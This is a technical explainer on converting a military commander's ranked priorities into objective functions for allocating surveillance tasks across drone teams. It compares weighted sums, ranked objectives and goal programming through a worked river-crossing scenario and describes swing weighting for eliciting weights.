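# Turning mission priorities into cost functions for allocating tasks across drone teams

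## From a commander's order to an allocation problem

Task allocation means deciding which member of a team does which job. For a team of uncrewed vehicles, such as drones that search an area or watch a road, software often decides, because the possible allocations soon become too numerous for a person to compare. The software uses a formula to score each allocation and picks the one with the best score.

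Commanders tell their staff that one task matters more than another, or that some things must not happen at all. Before software can act on such an order, someone has to turn it into weights, rewards and penalties. Mistakes at this step are hard to see. Even with only two drones and six tasks, the program can run without fault and find the highest-scoring plan, yet leave out the task the commander put first.

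### What the software receives and returns

An allocator, the program that shares out the tasks, needs five inputs:

- the vehicles, with the flying time and sensors of each
- the tasks, with the time that each takes and any equipment it calls for
- the travel times from the vehicles to the tasks and from one task to the next
- the limits that any plan has to respect, such as battery life or closed airspace
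- an objective function, which is the formula that gives every possible allocation a number for the software to maximise or minimise.

The output is an allocation, which assigns tasks to vehicles and sets the order in which each vehicle does them. It may leave some tasks undone, and must do so when the tasks need more flying time than the vehicles have.

In its basic form the problem needs one yes-or-no variable for each pairing of a vehicle with a task. Write xᵢⱼ = 1 if vehicle i does task j, and xᵢⱼ = 0 if it does not. Let sᵢⱼ be the task score, the value credited for doing task j with vehicle i after any reduction for delay, distance or risk. Let tᵢⱼ be the minutes the task takes that vehicle, and Tᵢ the minutes the vehicle can fly. The allocator then has to

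maximise Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to

Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every task j

Σⱼ tᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Tᵢ for every vehicle i

xᵢⱼ = 0 or 1.

The top line adds up the scores of all the tasks the vehicles do. The second line allows at most one vehicle per task, so two drones cannot both collect the score for the same road. The third keeps each vehicle within its flying time. The last two lines are constraints, which every allocation must meet even if breaking them would raise the score.

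This form simplifies the problem in two ways. It treats the minutes for each task as fixed, although travel time depends on where the vehicle was before, and fuller versions add variables for the route. It also adds the scores together, so two tasks worth 3 count for more than one task worth 5, which assumes the commander would accept that tradeoff.

### Central optimisation and auctions

A central optimiser collects all the inputs on one computer and searches for the allocation with the highest total. Trying every possibility works only for small teams, because each task can go to any vehicle or to none. That gives 729 combinations for two vehicles and six tasks, and about 10³¹ for ten vehicles and thirty tasks. The usual method, branch and bound, avoids checking most of them. It first allows vehicles to do fractions of tasks, which makes the problem easy and gives a total that no real allocation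 can exceed. It then fixes one variable at a time to yes or no, recalculates this ceiling for each branch, and discards any branch whose ceiling is no higher than the total of the best real allocation found so far. If the search runs to its end, it proves that no other allocation has a higher total than the one it found.

An auction spreads the work across the vehicles. Each one computes a bid for each task, usually from the score it would gain or the distance it would have to travel, and a fixed rule turns the bids into assignments. In *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2026), for example, each robot sorts all the robot–task bids by value and goes down the list, accepting each pair whose robot is still free and whose task still needs robots. Every robot applies this rule to its own estimate of where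 the others are, so they don't need to exchange bids. Other auctions assign one task per round. Each vehicle bids its marginal gain, which is the increase in its total score from adding a task to its plan. The highest bid wins, and the vehicles compute new bids for the remaining tasks.

Auctions suit teams with poor radio links, but usually without proof that the allocation is optimal. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025), they guarantee at least half the best possible score, and only where marginal gains diminish, meaning that a task never becomes worth more because of tasks already taken. Many realistic problems break this condition, according to the same paper. The standard methods it lists include the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), from *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*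 (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009). In CBBA, vehicles build lists of tasks, bid on each and settle conflicts by exchanging messages.

The loss from using an auction varies in practice. The review *Task Allocation in Mobile Robot Fleets* (2025) covers a comparison of three methods in which a one-task-at-a-time auction did worse on distance travelled and on scaling to larger problems. *Auction-Based Task Allocation with Energy-Conscientious Trajectory Optimization for AMR Fleets*, by Li, Bakshi and colleagues (2026), reports better results with factory robots. Over 505 scenarios, with 2 to 20 robots and up to 100 tasks, their auctions used 11.8% less energy on average than sending robots to the nearest task, and rescheduling took under 10 milliseconds.

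Their most useful finding here is that bids based on distance beat bids based on energy by 3.5% in uniform workspaces, even though the aim was to save energy. The quick formula for energy was off by 15.7%, enough to put some bids in the wrong order. Where friction varied enough across the floor, energy bids that accounted for the different zones beat distance bids by 2 to 2.4%. A score based on the right quantity can therefore give worse allocations than a crude substitute if that quantity is poorly estimated.

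The two approaches can also be combined. *Deployment of an Aerial Multi-agent System for Automated Task Execution* (2025) describes a system for underground mines in which a central program announces the tasks, the agents compute their own costs, and the central program then solves an integer problem much like the one above. The central computer therefore never needs the full state of every vehicle. The formulation also favors giving work to as many agents as possible. That may be sensible for a mine inspection, but it doesn't suit a commander who wants to hold a drone in reserve, and people giving orders are unlikely to look for this preference in the mathematics.

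The review of robot fleets also includes a method in which a human supervisor must approve the auction's result before it takes effect. Guillet, Grand and Lesire extended CBBA so that one party can bid on behalf of another, which allows anything from a fully decentralised team to one under full human control. Approval helps only if the supervisor can recognise a bad allocation, which is hard with thirty tasks on the screen. In all these systems, most of what the commander wants must be given to the software as numbers.

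### How orders state priorities

Military orders express priorities in several ways, few of them numerical. Commander's intent is a short statement of why the operation is taking place and what the situation should look like at the end, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan no longer fits. The idea is old. The chapter *Command*, from an earlier U.S. Army manual, opens with a 1944 instruction to commanders to judge a decision by whether it furthers the higher commander's intentions. Priority of effort covers only which unit or task receives support first when there is not enough for all.

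Ranked lists come closest to what an allocator needs. *Army Targeting* (2023), a U.S. Army field manual, starts from the premise that targets in large-scale combat "far exceed" the resources available to find and affect them. The staff therefore draws up a high-payoff target list, which ranks the targets that matter most to the friendly plan in each phase of the operation. A working group recommends the ranking, and the commander approves or amends it. The manual advises against setting too many priorities because they dilute the effort.

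In reconnaissance, tasks come from priority intelligence requirements, which Cline, Evans and Harrington (2025) describe in *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* as the key questions that drive the collection and analysis of intelligence. A collection manager breaks each question into indicators, the signs that would help to answer it, and then into specific items of information that a sensor can collect. A drone team on a surveillance mission is assigned tasks at this last level. Its task list might contain "watch this crossing", but the software never receives the original question that explains why the crossing needs watching.

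All of these statements give an order of importance, but not how much more one item matters than another. If A ranks above B and B above C, then scores of 5, 3 and 2 fit the ranking, and so do 100, 3 and 2. Two Bs outweigh one A under the first set of scores, but it takes 34 under the second. The ranking doesn't determine which set is right, because the commander has not specified how many Bs to give up for an A.

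This gap does little damage between people, because a staff officer faces one choice at a time, knows why the order exists, and can ask questions. The foreword to *FM 3-0*, the Army's manual on operations, calls for leaders who apply doctrine "with judgment", and a ranked list is written for such a reader. But an allocator compares thousands of combinations at once and needs the rate for all of them before it starts.

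An item's rank on the list may also reflect more than its importance. The U.S. Army tells staffs ranking targets to consider the sequence in which the targets will appear, how well sensors can detect and track them, and whether the force can engage them and achieve the desired effect. A target may therefore rank low because it is hard to find. If an engineer turns that low rank into a low score, and the objective function then subtracts more for the task's difficulty, the same difficulty counts twice. The engineer can avoid this by asking the staff the reason for each item's rank before scoring it.

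Staffs that use numerical weights have sometimes found them difficult. In April 2016 the U.S. Army issued a change to its 2014 manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations*, in part to correct errors in how to weight evaluation criteria. Careful methods for getting weights from a commander all rely on asking about tradeoffs instead of ranks.

### Preferences and limits

Some parts of an order should never become weights. The targeting manual requires staffs to work within the rules of engagement and the law of war, and it describes two kinds of lists of such limits. A no-strike list covers objects and people under legal or other protection. A restricted target list covers valid targets with conditions, such as a ban on daytime action or a duty to limit collateral damage.

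Both kinds of list should be translated into constraints. Giving a place on the no-strike list a score of zero or a penalty would wrongly treat it as a target of low value. For an absolute ban, the engineer fixes xᵢⱼ at 0 for every vehicle, which removes the forbidden pairings from the problem. For a condition on timing, the constraint allows the task only within certain hours. Unarmed surveillance teams face similar limits, such as closed airspace over a hospital.

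**Example – A ban written as a penalty**

An engineer sets a penalty of 4 for flying through closed airspace. A task worth 5 lies on the other side, and the drone can reach it in time only by the direct route. Flying through scores 5 minus 4, or 1, while leaving the drone idle scores 0, so the software sends the drone through. Raising the penalty to 6 would prevent this flight, but the software would still choose a route through the airspace that reached two such tasks, because it would score 10 minus 6, or 4.

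A penalty larger than the sum of all the scores has the same effect as a constraint, but it can stop working if someone adds tasks or raises a score without increasing the penalty. Writing the constraint directly avoids this problem.

The opposite mistake is to turn a preference into a constraint. An engineer may read "the radar site is the first priority" and require every allocation to include the site. The allocator will then drop any number of other tasks to include it. If no drone has the range to reach the site, no allocation satisfies the constraint and the program returns nothing, even though the drones could have done other useful work.

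A statement is a preference, and needs a weight, if the commander would accept a breach of it for a large enough gain. If no gain would justify a breach, it is a limit. The wording alone does not always show which one the commander means. For example, "Do not lose the drones" may be a limit on a training flight but only a strong preference in a battle.

### The river scenario

Three drones will scout the ground ahead of a force preparing to cross a river. Each drone can fly for 60 minutes. The commander's order ranks six tasks: the radar site first, then the two crossings, then the three villages. Following that ranking, the staff gives the radar site a score of 5, each crossing 3 and each village 2. Nothing reduces the scores for delay or risk yet, so each task's score is also its weight, which sets how much the task counts relative to the others.

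| Task | How many | Minutes each, travel included | Score each | Score per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the radar site | 1 | 60 | 5 | 0.083 |
| Watch a crossing | 2 | 30 | 3 | 0.100 |
| Check a village for civilian movement | 3 | 20 | 2 | 0.100 |

The tasks take 180 minutes in total, exactly the combined flight time of three drones. One drone examines the radar site, another watches both crossings, and the third checks the villages, for a total score of 17. Any positive scores would give the same allocation because there is time for every task. A rehearsal with the full team would therefore not reveal a weighting error, meaning a weight that misstates the tradeoff the commander would accept.

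Then one drone fails before launch. There are 729 ways to assign each of the six tasks to one of the two remaining drones or leave it undone, and 183 of them keep both drones within their 60 minutes. The table shows the main options.

| One drone | The other drone | Total score | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crossings | All three villages | 12 | Radar site |
| Radar site | Both crossings | 11 | Three villages |
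| Radar site | All three villages | 11 | Two crossings |
| Radar site | One crossing, one village | 10 | One crossing, two villages |
| One crossing, one village | One crossing, one village | 10 | Radar site, one village |

The optimal allocation drops the commander's first priority. The search is correct, because no task scores more than 0.1 per minute and the two drones have 120 minutes between them, so no allocation can score more than 12.

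The optimal allocation leaves out the radar site because that task uses a whole drone. The site scores 5, more than any other single task, but the same drone could earn 6 from the two crossings or the three villages. With the other scores unchanged, the radar site's score must exceed 6 to guarantee its place in the optimal allocation. At exactly 6, three allocations tie at 12, and the choice between them depends on how the program breaks ties.

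The figure of 6 depends in turn on the scores of the lower priorities. The radar site scores r, each crossing c and each village v. Without the radar site, two drones can do everything else, for a total of 2c + 3v. With it, the other drone does either the crossings or the villages, whichever have the higher total. The radar site is therefore included when r is greater than the smaller of 2c and 3v. Scores of 5, 4 and 1 give the same ranking as before and the same 5 for the radar site, but the site is now included because the villages together score only 3.

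Raising the radar site's score to 7 puts it back in the plan, but the software may then drop either the crossings or the villages, even though the order ranks crossings higher. Two crossings at 3 points each and three villages at 2 points each both add 6, so the plan scores 13 with either group.

The commander might not object to the original plan of 12, because it completes five tasks and the best alternatives complete three or four. A commander who wanted the radar site examined because its radar could detect the crossing force would object strongly, but one who put the site first on a list of useful things to know might not.

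The solution method also matters. Suppose the two drones run an auction, one task per round, on the original scores of 5, 3 and 2. In the first round, both make their highest bid, 5, for the radar site, and the winner has no time left for other work. The other drone then takes the two crossings, for a total of 11. This allocation follows the commander's ranking exactly but does not maximise the objective function. Replacing the auction with an exact optimiser would raise the score to 12 and drop the radar site from the plan.

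## Choosing how priorities combine: weighted sums, ranked objectives and goals

The two-drone plan left out the radar site because the software added up the task scores, and the site scored less than the tasks it would have displaced. Instead of adding scores, a planner can rank the aims and pursue them in order, or set a target for each aim and penalise any shortfall. These three forms of objective function can give three different plans for the same two drones and six tasks.

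All three forms start from a separate measure, fₖ(x), of what an allocation x achieves on each aim k. In the river scenario, f₁ is the number of radar sites examined (0 or 1), f₂ the number of crossings watched (0 to 2) and f₃ the number of villages checked (0 to 3).

A planner can rule out most allocations before choosing how to combine priorities. For example, checking two villages is worse than checking three if nothing else changes. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if no change can improve it on one aim without making it worse on another. Marler and Arora (2004), in *Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering*, describe this as the main definition of an optimum with several objectives. If tasks of the same kind are interchangeable, four plans are Pareto-efficient.

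| Plan | Radar site | Crossings | Villages | Score at 5, 3 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No radar | 0 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| No villages | 1 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| No crossings | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Mixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Efficiency alone cannot settle the choice among these four, which depends on what the commander would give up.

### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each result by a weight and adds the products:

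maximise Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x).

With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the weighted sum selects the no-radar plan, as before. A weighted sum assumes that a gain on one aim can make up for a loss on any other at a fixed rate. With a weight of 3 for crossings and 2 for villages, a crossing is worth one and a half villages, whether the team has checked no villages or two.

The river aims are all counts of tasks, but most missions also involve minutes, metres or probabilities, and then the choice of units affects the result. Suppose a plan takes 50 minutes and 40 kilometres of flying, with time and distance weighted equally. If the software records distance in metres, distance adds 40,000 to the total and time adds 50, so time has almost no influence. If it uses kilometres, distance adds 40, which is less than time adds.

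Normalisation removes the units. The engineer chooses a lower end Lₖ and an upper end Uₖ for each aim and rescales the result:

f̂ₖ(x) = (fₖ(x) − Lₖ) / (Uₖ − Lₖ).

The rescaled result usually lies between 0 and 1, and the software maximises Σₖ wₖ f̂ₖ(x). Marler and Arora compare four such transformations and call this one the most robust.

The range can still affect the total considerably after normalising. One extra unit on aim k now adds wₖ / (Uₖ − Lₖ) to the total, so doubling the range has the same effect as halving the weight. In the river scenario, the ranges are 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and 0 to 3, so the normalised results are the fractions of each kind of task completed. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in the same 5:3:2 ratio as before, the radar site is now worth 0.5, each crossing 0.15 and each village about 0.07. The no-villages plan scores highest, at 0.8, and the no-radar plan scores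 lowest, at 0.5.

Both versions use the same ratio, but one applies it to single tasks and the other to whole groups of tasks. Applying it to single tasks gave the commander's first priority the smallest weight of the three groups. An engineer who hears "villages count 2" should ask whether the 2 applies to each village or to all of them together.

Marler and Arora give two ways to set the upper end of a cost's range. The first is to optimise each objective alone and take the highest value of that cost among the resulting plans. The second is to use the highest cost possible, or an engineer's estimate of it. *Trade-off for Secure UAV-ISCC Systems* (2026), which deals with an uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV) that communicates, senses and computes, divides each of its three measures by a bound found by optimising that measure alone.

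*AirFed* (2025), on drones that process data for users on the ground, minimises a weighted sum of time and energy. It scales each one using the lowest and highest values observed across all training episodes and all the algorithms compared. The effect of the weights therefore depends on which algorithms were included and how badly the worst one performed.

**Example – A bad plan changes the choice between two good ones**

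A fast plan takes 40 minutes and 300 watt-hours, while a frugal plan takes 50 minutes and 250 watt-hours. Time and energy each have a weight of 0.5, and lower totals are better. When time is scaled over a range of 40 to 60 minutes and energy over 200 to 400 watt-hours, the fast plan totals 0.25 and the frugal plan 0.375, so the software picks the fast plan.

A test then produces a third plan that takes 140 minutes and 300 watt-hours. Nobody would fly it, but it widens the time range to 40 to 140 minutes, which reduces the value of a minute from 10 watt-hours to 2. The fast plan's cost stays at 0.25, but the frugal plan's cost falls to 0.175, so the frugal plan now wins.

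The engineer can prevent this by fixing the ranges before comparing plans and recording them next to the weights.

### Ranked objectives

A lexicographic objective works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. The software solves one problem per aim, starting with the highest:

Stage 1: find f₁\*, the largest possible value of f₁(x).

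Stage 2: find f₂\*, the largest value of f₂(x) among allocations with f₁(x) = f₁\*.

Stage 3: maximise f₃(x) among allocations with f₁(x) = f₁\* and f₂(x) = f₂\*.

In the river scenario, the first stage shows that the team can examine the radar site, so every later stage must include that task. The second stage shows that the other drone can watch both crossings. No time remains for the third stage, so the team checks no villages. The task-by-task auction produced the same plan.

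Ranking objectives doesn't require specifying how much of one is worth how much of another, so it suits a mission order that doesn't say. But it assumes that no gain on a lower objective can make up for any loss on a higher one. If watching crossings ranks above reaching villages, the team would skip a hundred villages to watch one more crossing, and on a mission flown every day it might never reach the villages.

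A related problem arises when the first aim is measured finely, because two plans will rarely tie on it and the lower aims will hardly ever count. If the first aim is the earliest finish, timed to the second, a plan that finishes one second sooner will win even if it does half as much other work. To correct this, the second stage can accept any allocation with f₁(x) ≥ f₁\* − ε, where the tolerance ε is the loss on the first aim that the commander would regard as negligible.

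The engineer must also check what the top-ranked objective measures. *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) ranks two objectives for drones delivering supplies after a disaster. It first maximises the number of tasks assigned, all of which must meet their deadlines, and then minimises the sum of arrival times. This order puts completing tasks above efficiency but counts every task equally. In the river scenario, it would select the no-radar plan, because two drones can do at most five tasks. The commander ranked the tasks themselves, so the objective needs a separate stage for each rank.

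Liu and Zhang also explain that their drones are often out of radio contact, so each uses local scores that approximate the ranked objective instead of optimising it directly. When a task is close to its deadline and unattended, the algorithm adds a large constant to the task's value. They report that the constant's exact size doesn't matter as long as it is large enough to favour the task, so adding this weight has the same effect as ranking the task above others.

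### Weights that imitate a ranking

An engineer can reproduce a whole ranking this way when the available software accepts only a weighted sum. Each task's weight must exceed the sum of the weights of all the tasks ranked below it. In whole numbers, with each village at 1:

- the three villages add up to 3, so a crossing needs 4
- two crossings and three villages add up to 11, so the radar site needs 12.

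With weights of 12, 4 and 1, the no-villages plan scores 20, the mixed plan 17, the no-crossings plan 15 and the no-radar plan 11. Weights of 5, 4 and 1 also select the no-villages plan here, but only because of the flying times. If a second drone failed, the last one could score 8 from the crossings but only 5 from the radar site under these weights. With weights of 12, 4 and 1, it would still go to the radar site, because all the lower-priority tasks together are worth less than that site.

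These weights depend on the task list. A fourth village would bring the villages' total weight to 4, equal to that of one crossing, so the engineer would have to raise the weight of each crossing to 5 and that of the radar site to 15.

The weights also grow quickly with the number of levels. With nine tasks at each level, every level needs ten times the weight of the one below, so six levels need weights from 1 to 100,000. Many solvers stop searching once the best plan found is within a set fraction, often 0.01%, of the upper bound on the total. On a total of 100,000, that fraction is 10, while all nine tasks at the lowest level add up to only 9. The solver may therefore leave out all nine, even though the drones have time for them, and still report the plan as optimal.

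With seventeen levels, the top weight is 10¹⁶ and the arithmetic itself fails. The usual computer format for decimal numbers holds about sixteen digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again. Tightening the solver's tolerance cannot recover the lost digit. Solving in stages avoids both problems because each stage uses only its own small numbers, but it requires one solver run per level.

### Goals and penalties for shortfall

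Commanders sometimes want enough of something and have little use for more. Goal programming expresses this with a target gₖ for each aim, a shortfall dₖ and a penalty pₖ for each unit of shortfall:

minimise Σₖ pₖ dₖ

subject to fₖ(x) + dₖ ≥ gₖ and dₖ ≥ 0 for every aim k.

Suppose the commander wants the radar site examined, at least one crossing watched and at least one village checked. In the mixed plan, one drone spends 60 minutes at the radar site and the other spends 50 minutes on a crossing and a village. This meets all three targets, so the total penalty is 0. Each of the other efficient plans misses one target, so the mixed plan has the lowest total for any positive penalties.

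The penalties matter once the team can't meet every target. If only one drone remained, and the penalties were 5 for missing the radar site, 3 for missing a crossing and 2 for missing a village, examining the radar site would incur a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5. Examining a crossing and a village instead would also incur a penalty of 5, for the missed radar site. Because the two plans tie, the engineer still needs to know which targets the commander would give up to meet others. Even so, the program returns a plan, which it could not do if the targets were constraints.

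A target changes the result only if it is low enough for some plan to exceed it, since work beyond the target earns no credit. If the targets are raised to one radar site, two crossings and three villages, and the penalties stay at 5, 3 and 2, the total penalty is always 17 minus the weighted-sum score. The no-radar plan then has the lowest penalty, so both methods choose it.

Low targets can waste capacity. With all three drones available, a plan that completes all six tasks has the same penalty, 0, as the mixed plan with the third drone left on the ground. A second stage fixes this by choosing the plan with the highest ordinary score among those with the lowest penalty.

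### A plan that no weights can select

An engineer who liked the mixed plan might try to get it from a weighted sum by adjusting the weights, but no positive weights will select it. Let the radar site score r, each crossing c and each village v. The mixed plan scores r + c + v. To be selected, it must do at least as well as both of the other plans that include the radar site:

- against the no-villages plan, r + c + v ≥ r + 2c, so v ≥ c
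- against the no-crossings plan, r + c + v ≥ r + 3v, so c ≥ 2v.

A village would have to score at least as much as a crossing, and a crossing at least twice as much as a village. A village's score v would then have to satisfy v ≥ 2v, which no positive number does. The radar site's score cancels out, so raising it doesn't help.

A graph of the three plans that include the radar site, with crossings on the horizontal axis and villages on the vertical axis, shows why. The no-villages plan lies at (2, 0), the no-crossings plan at (0, 3) and the mixed plan at (1, 1). The midpoint of the first two is (1, 1.5), directly above the mixed plan. For any positive weights, the average of the first two plans' scores therefore exceeds the mixed plan's score, so at least one of them must score higher than the mixed plan.

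The mixed plan lies in a dent in the set of efficient plans, and weighted sums miss plans in dents. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) uses a geometrical argument to explain that the method reaches all parts of the efficient set only when the curve of efficient points is convex, meaning it has no dents. Task allocation is prone to dents because drones do whole tasks. If the second drone could check half a village, it could fill its 60 minutes exactly with a crossing and one and a half villages, and the plan would lie on the line.

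Das and Dennis also found that evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced plans, even on a convex curve, because each weight corresponds to a slope of the curve. Trying many weights is therefore an unreliable way to survey the options. In the river scenario, a thousand settings would produce only three of the four efficient plans, most of them hundreds of times. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) compares ways of sampling weights that avoid some of this redundancy, but no choice of weights can reach a plan in a dent in the curve.

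The proof assumes that tasks of the same kind have the same weight. If one crossing and one village scored 4 each, every other crossing and village scored 1, and the radar scored 5, the mixed plan would total 13 and the no-radar plan 11. An engineer should ask about such differences first, since the commander may consider one village more important than the others.

If the tasks really are alike, the engineer can change the formula. *A note on weighted criteria methods for compromise solutions in multi-objective optimization* (1996) considers generalised weighted criteria that keep the advantages of the linear form without this limitation. One remedy is to minimise the largest weighted shortfall:

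minimise maxₖ wₖ (zₖ − fₖ(x)),

where zₖ is the best result the team could achieve on aim k alone. In the river scenario these best results are 1, 2 and 3. With the original weights, the no-radar plan has a largest shortfall of 5, for the missed site. The no-villages plan has 3 × 2 = 6, and the no-crossings plan 2 × 3 = 6. The mixed plan misses one crossing, for 3, and two villages, for 4, so its largest shortfall is 4 and it wins. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, analyse methods that use formulas of this general type, called scalarising functions, to split a problem with several objectives into a set of single-objective problems.

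This formula counts only the worst shortfall. Suppose the radar site goes out of range and nobody updates its best result from 1 to 0. Every plan then has a shortfall of at least 5, and a plan that does one crossing and one village ties with a plan that does all five remaining tasks. A second stage that maximises the ordinary score among the tied plans breaks the tie.

### What recent drone papers choose

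Weighted sums are common in recent work on drones, but the reasons for the weights vary widely. *Improved particle swarm optimization algorithm* (2025) combines the total distance flown and the longest time any drone takes into one cost, and treats the allocation with the lowest cost as optimal. Whether that allocation is also best for the mission depends on how the formula combines distance and time.

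*AGCo-MATA* (2025), which assigns tasks to drones and ground vehicles, runs its methods under different weights on travel distance and time and reports how both totals change. It leaves the choice of weights to whoever issues the tasks, but advises a higher weight on time when tasks are urgent or distances are long.

One set of weights may also not suit a whole mission. In *Trajectory Optimization in Single and Dual-UAV Bearing-Only Target Localization* (2026), two drones locate a target from the directions in which they see it. The objective combines the information they gather with the angle between their lines of sight. The paper argues against constant weights because the relative importance of these two terms changes as the target moves. Its method normalises the terms so that neither dominates, and keeps a weight that the user sets by hand.

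*Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (Shakeel, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) combines seven normalised objectives, including completion time, energy use, coverage of victims and how evenly the drones share the work. Their weights add up to 1. An eighth coefficient weights a penalty for any region that receives less rescue capability than it requires, as in goal programming. The paper gives no values for these eight numbers and no reasons for choosing them. Seven other formulas also have weights, bringing the total number of weights to more than thirty.

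The missing eighth value, the coefficient on capability shortfall, matters most. If each normalised objective stays between 0 and 1, the other seven terms together can change the total by at most 1. With a coefficient of 100, a shortfall of more than 0.01 would outweigh all seven, and the formula would behave like a ranking with rescue capability at the top. With a coefficient of 0.1, a shortfall of 1 would count for only a tenth of their full range, so the software could leave a region short of rescue capability to save time and energy.

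Shakeel and colleagues report a mission success rate of about 98% in simulations with 50 drones and ten regions, compared with 93% for the best of four simpler methods. This is evidence for the system as a whole, but it doesn't establish that a rescue coordinator would accept the tradeoffs in the weights, since no coordinator helped set them.

### What speaks for each form

Marler and Arora conclude that no single approach is best, and that the choice depends on the information available, the user's preferences, the kind of solution needed and the software. For a drone team, the information available is usually the commander's order, so its wording is a good place to start when choosing an approach.

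A weighted sum suits a commander who can say how much of one aim to trade for another and would accept the same rate throughout. It needs only one run of the solver and always returns an efficient plan if the weights are positive. An older software manual, *Optimization Toolbox*, warns that weights don't necessarily correspond to the relative importance of the objectives. The radar site's score of 5 is an example, so a weighted sum needs more checking against actual plans than ranked objectives or goals do.

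A ranked objective suits an order that gives one task absolute priority over the others. Staff can explain the result without numbers, and the ranking doesn't depend on normalisation. Ranking works best with few levels and with top aims that the team can fully satisfy, such as examining one radar site, which leaves capacity for the rest.

Goals suit priorities phrased as "at least one crossing" or "a look at the villages". They can select balanced plans that weighted sums cannot, and commanders often find it easier to set targets than to say how much of one objective they would trade for another. The staff has to review the targets whenever the team gains or loses a drone, because a target that keeps two drones fully occupied may leave a third with nothing to do.

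An engineer can also combine the forms. If the commander insists on the radar site but would trade crossings against villages, the first stage can secure the site and the second can maximise a weighted sum of the rest. The original scores leave those two groups tied, so the commander would still have to say which one to prefer.

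## Getting weights from the commander

A weighted sum needs a weight for every aim, and goal programming needs a penalty for every shortfall. Orders rarely contain either, so the staff or the engineer has to ask the commander. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, say that a question about each aim's importance alone is inadequately defined, because it leaves out how much the results on that aim can vary.

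### A value function and a weight for each aim

Multi-attribute utility theory gives the answers a definite meaning. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set it out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Keeney (1971), in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, had already stated some of its theorems, with funding from the U.S. Army Research Office. In its simplest form, the total value of an allocation x is

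v(x) = Σₖ wₖ vₖ(fₖ(x)).

The value function vₖ converts the result on aim k into a number from 0 (the worst result in the range) to 1 (the best). The weights wₖ add up to 1. The normalisation in the previous section is the special case in which every value function is a straight line.

Adding the terms is valid only if tradeoffs among some aims never depend on the results for the others. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes this as one of the most widely used conditions. To test the condition in the river scenario, the engineer can ask how many villages the commander would give up to watch a second crossing, first with the radar site examined and then without. If a crossing has little use until the force knows what the radar covers, the two answers will differ, and no single set of weights can represent both. The engineer could then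 replace "crossings watched" with "crossings the force could use".

Missions that may fail need a stricter condition, additive independence. Consider two gambles:

- an equal chance of getting both the radar site and the crossings, or neither
- an equal chance of getting only the radar site, or only the crossings.

Both gambles give a 50% chance of each result, so an additive formula scores them equally. A commander who must bring something back would prefer the second. The lecture notes *Multiattribute Utility Theory* describe the additive form as acceptable when there is little uncertainty, and as a first approximation for complex problems.

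Keeney's *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives more general formulas that have the additive one as a special case. For two aims, such a formula is

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

If the radar site alone and the crossings alone are each worth 0.7, the last coefficient is −0.4. The first gamble is then worth 0.5 and the second 0.7, which matches the cautious commander's preference. The commander has to answer another question for every pair of aims that interact.

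### Swing weighting

Swing weighting attaches each weight to a stated improvement, from the worst result on an aim to the best. The engineer takes the commander through four steps:

1. Agree on the worst and best results the team could achieve on each aim in this mission.
2. Ask the commander to imagine the worst result on every aim, and to choose the one aim to raise to its best. Give that improvement 100 points.
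3. Ask which aim to raise next, and how many points that improvement is worth compared with the 100. Repeat for the rest.
4. Divide each number of points by the total.

Suppose the commander of the river force gives these answers:

| Improvement | Points | Weight | Score per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar site unseen to seen | 100 | 0.53 | 100 |
| Crossings watched, none to two | 60 | 0.32 | 30 |
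| Villages checked, none to three | 30 | 0.16 | 10 |

The last column divides the points by the number of tasks, which assumes that tasks within each group, crossings or villages, add equal value. With two drones, the no-villages plan now scores 160, the mixed plan 140, the no-crossings plan 130 and the no-radar plan 90. The original scores of 5, 3 and 2 left out the radar site, while the new ones put it first and break the tie between crossings and villages.

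**Example – A class weight applied to every task**

An engineer reads the points column and enters 100 for the radar site, 60 for each crossing and 30 for each village. Nobody notices the mistake in a trial with two drones, because the software still picks the no-villages plan, which scores 220 against 210 for the no-radar plan.

Then a second drone fails. The last drone can score 100 at the radar site or 120 at the crossings, so the software sends it to the crossings. With the correct scores, the crossings would be worth 60 and the drone would go to the radar site.

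The weights also depend on the ranges. If only one crossing is within reach, that aim can improve only from none to one, and its points fall from 60 to 30. The total falls from 190 to 160, so all three weights change, to 0.63, 0.19 and 0.19. If the engineer updates the range but keeps the old weights, the one crossing receives the whole 0.32 and counts as much as six villages instead of three. Storing the scores per task avoids this, because the scores of 100, 30 and 10 stay the same.

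The commander needs to be asked separately whether the steps are equal. Suppose the commander says the first crossing is worth 45 of the 60 points and the first village 20 of the 30. The mixed plan then scores 100 + 45 + 20 = 165, more than the no-villages plan's 160. Curved value functions can therefore lead to a plan that weights alone could not.

When several officers share the decision, Parnell and Trainor's method has each officer divide 100 points among the measures. Those with outlying answers explain their reasoning, and the group votes again until it agrees on a ranking. Each officer then assigns points consistent with that ranking, and the analyst averages them. The analyst records any remaining disagreement and tests whether it changes the preferred option, which it often doesn't.

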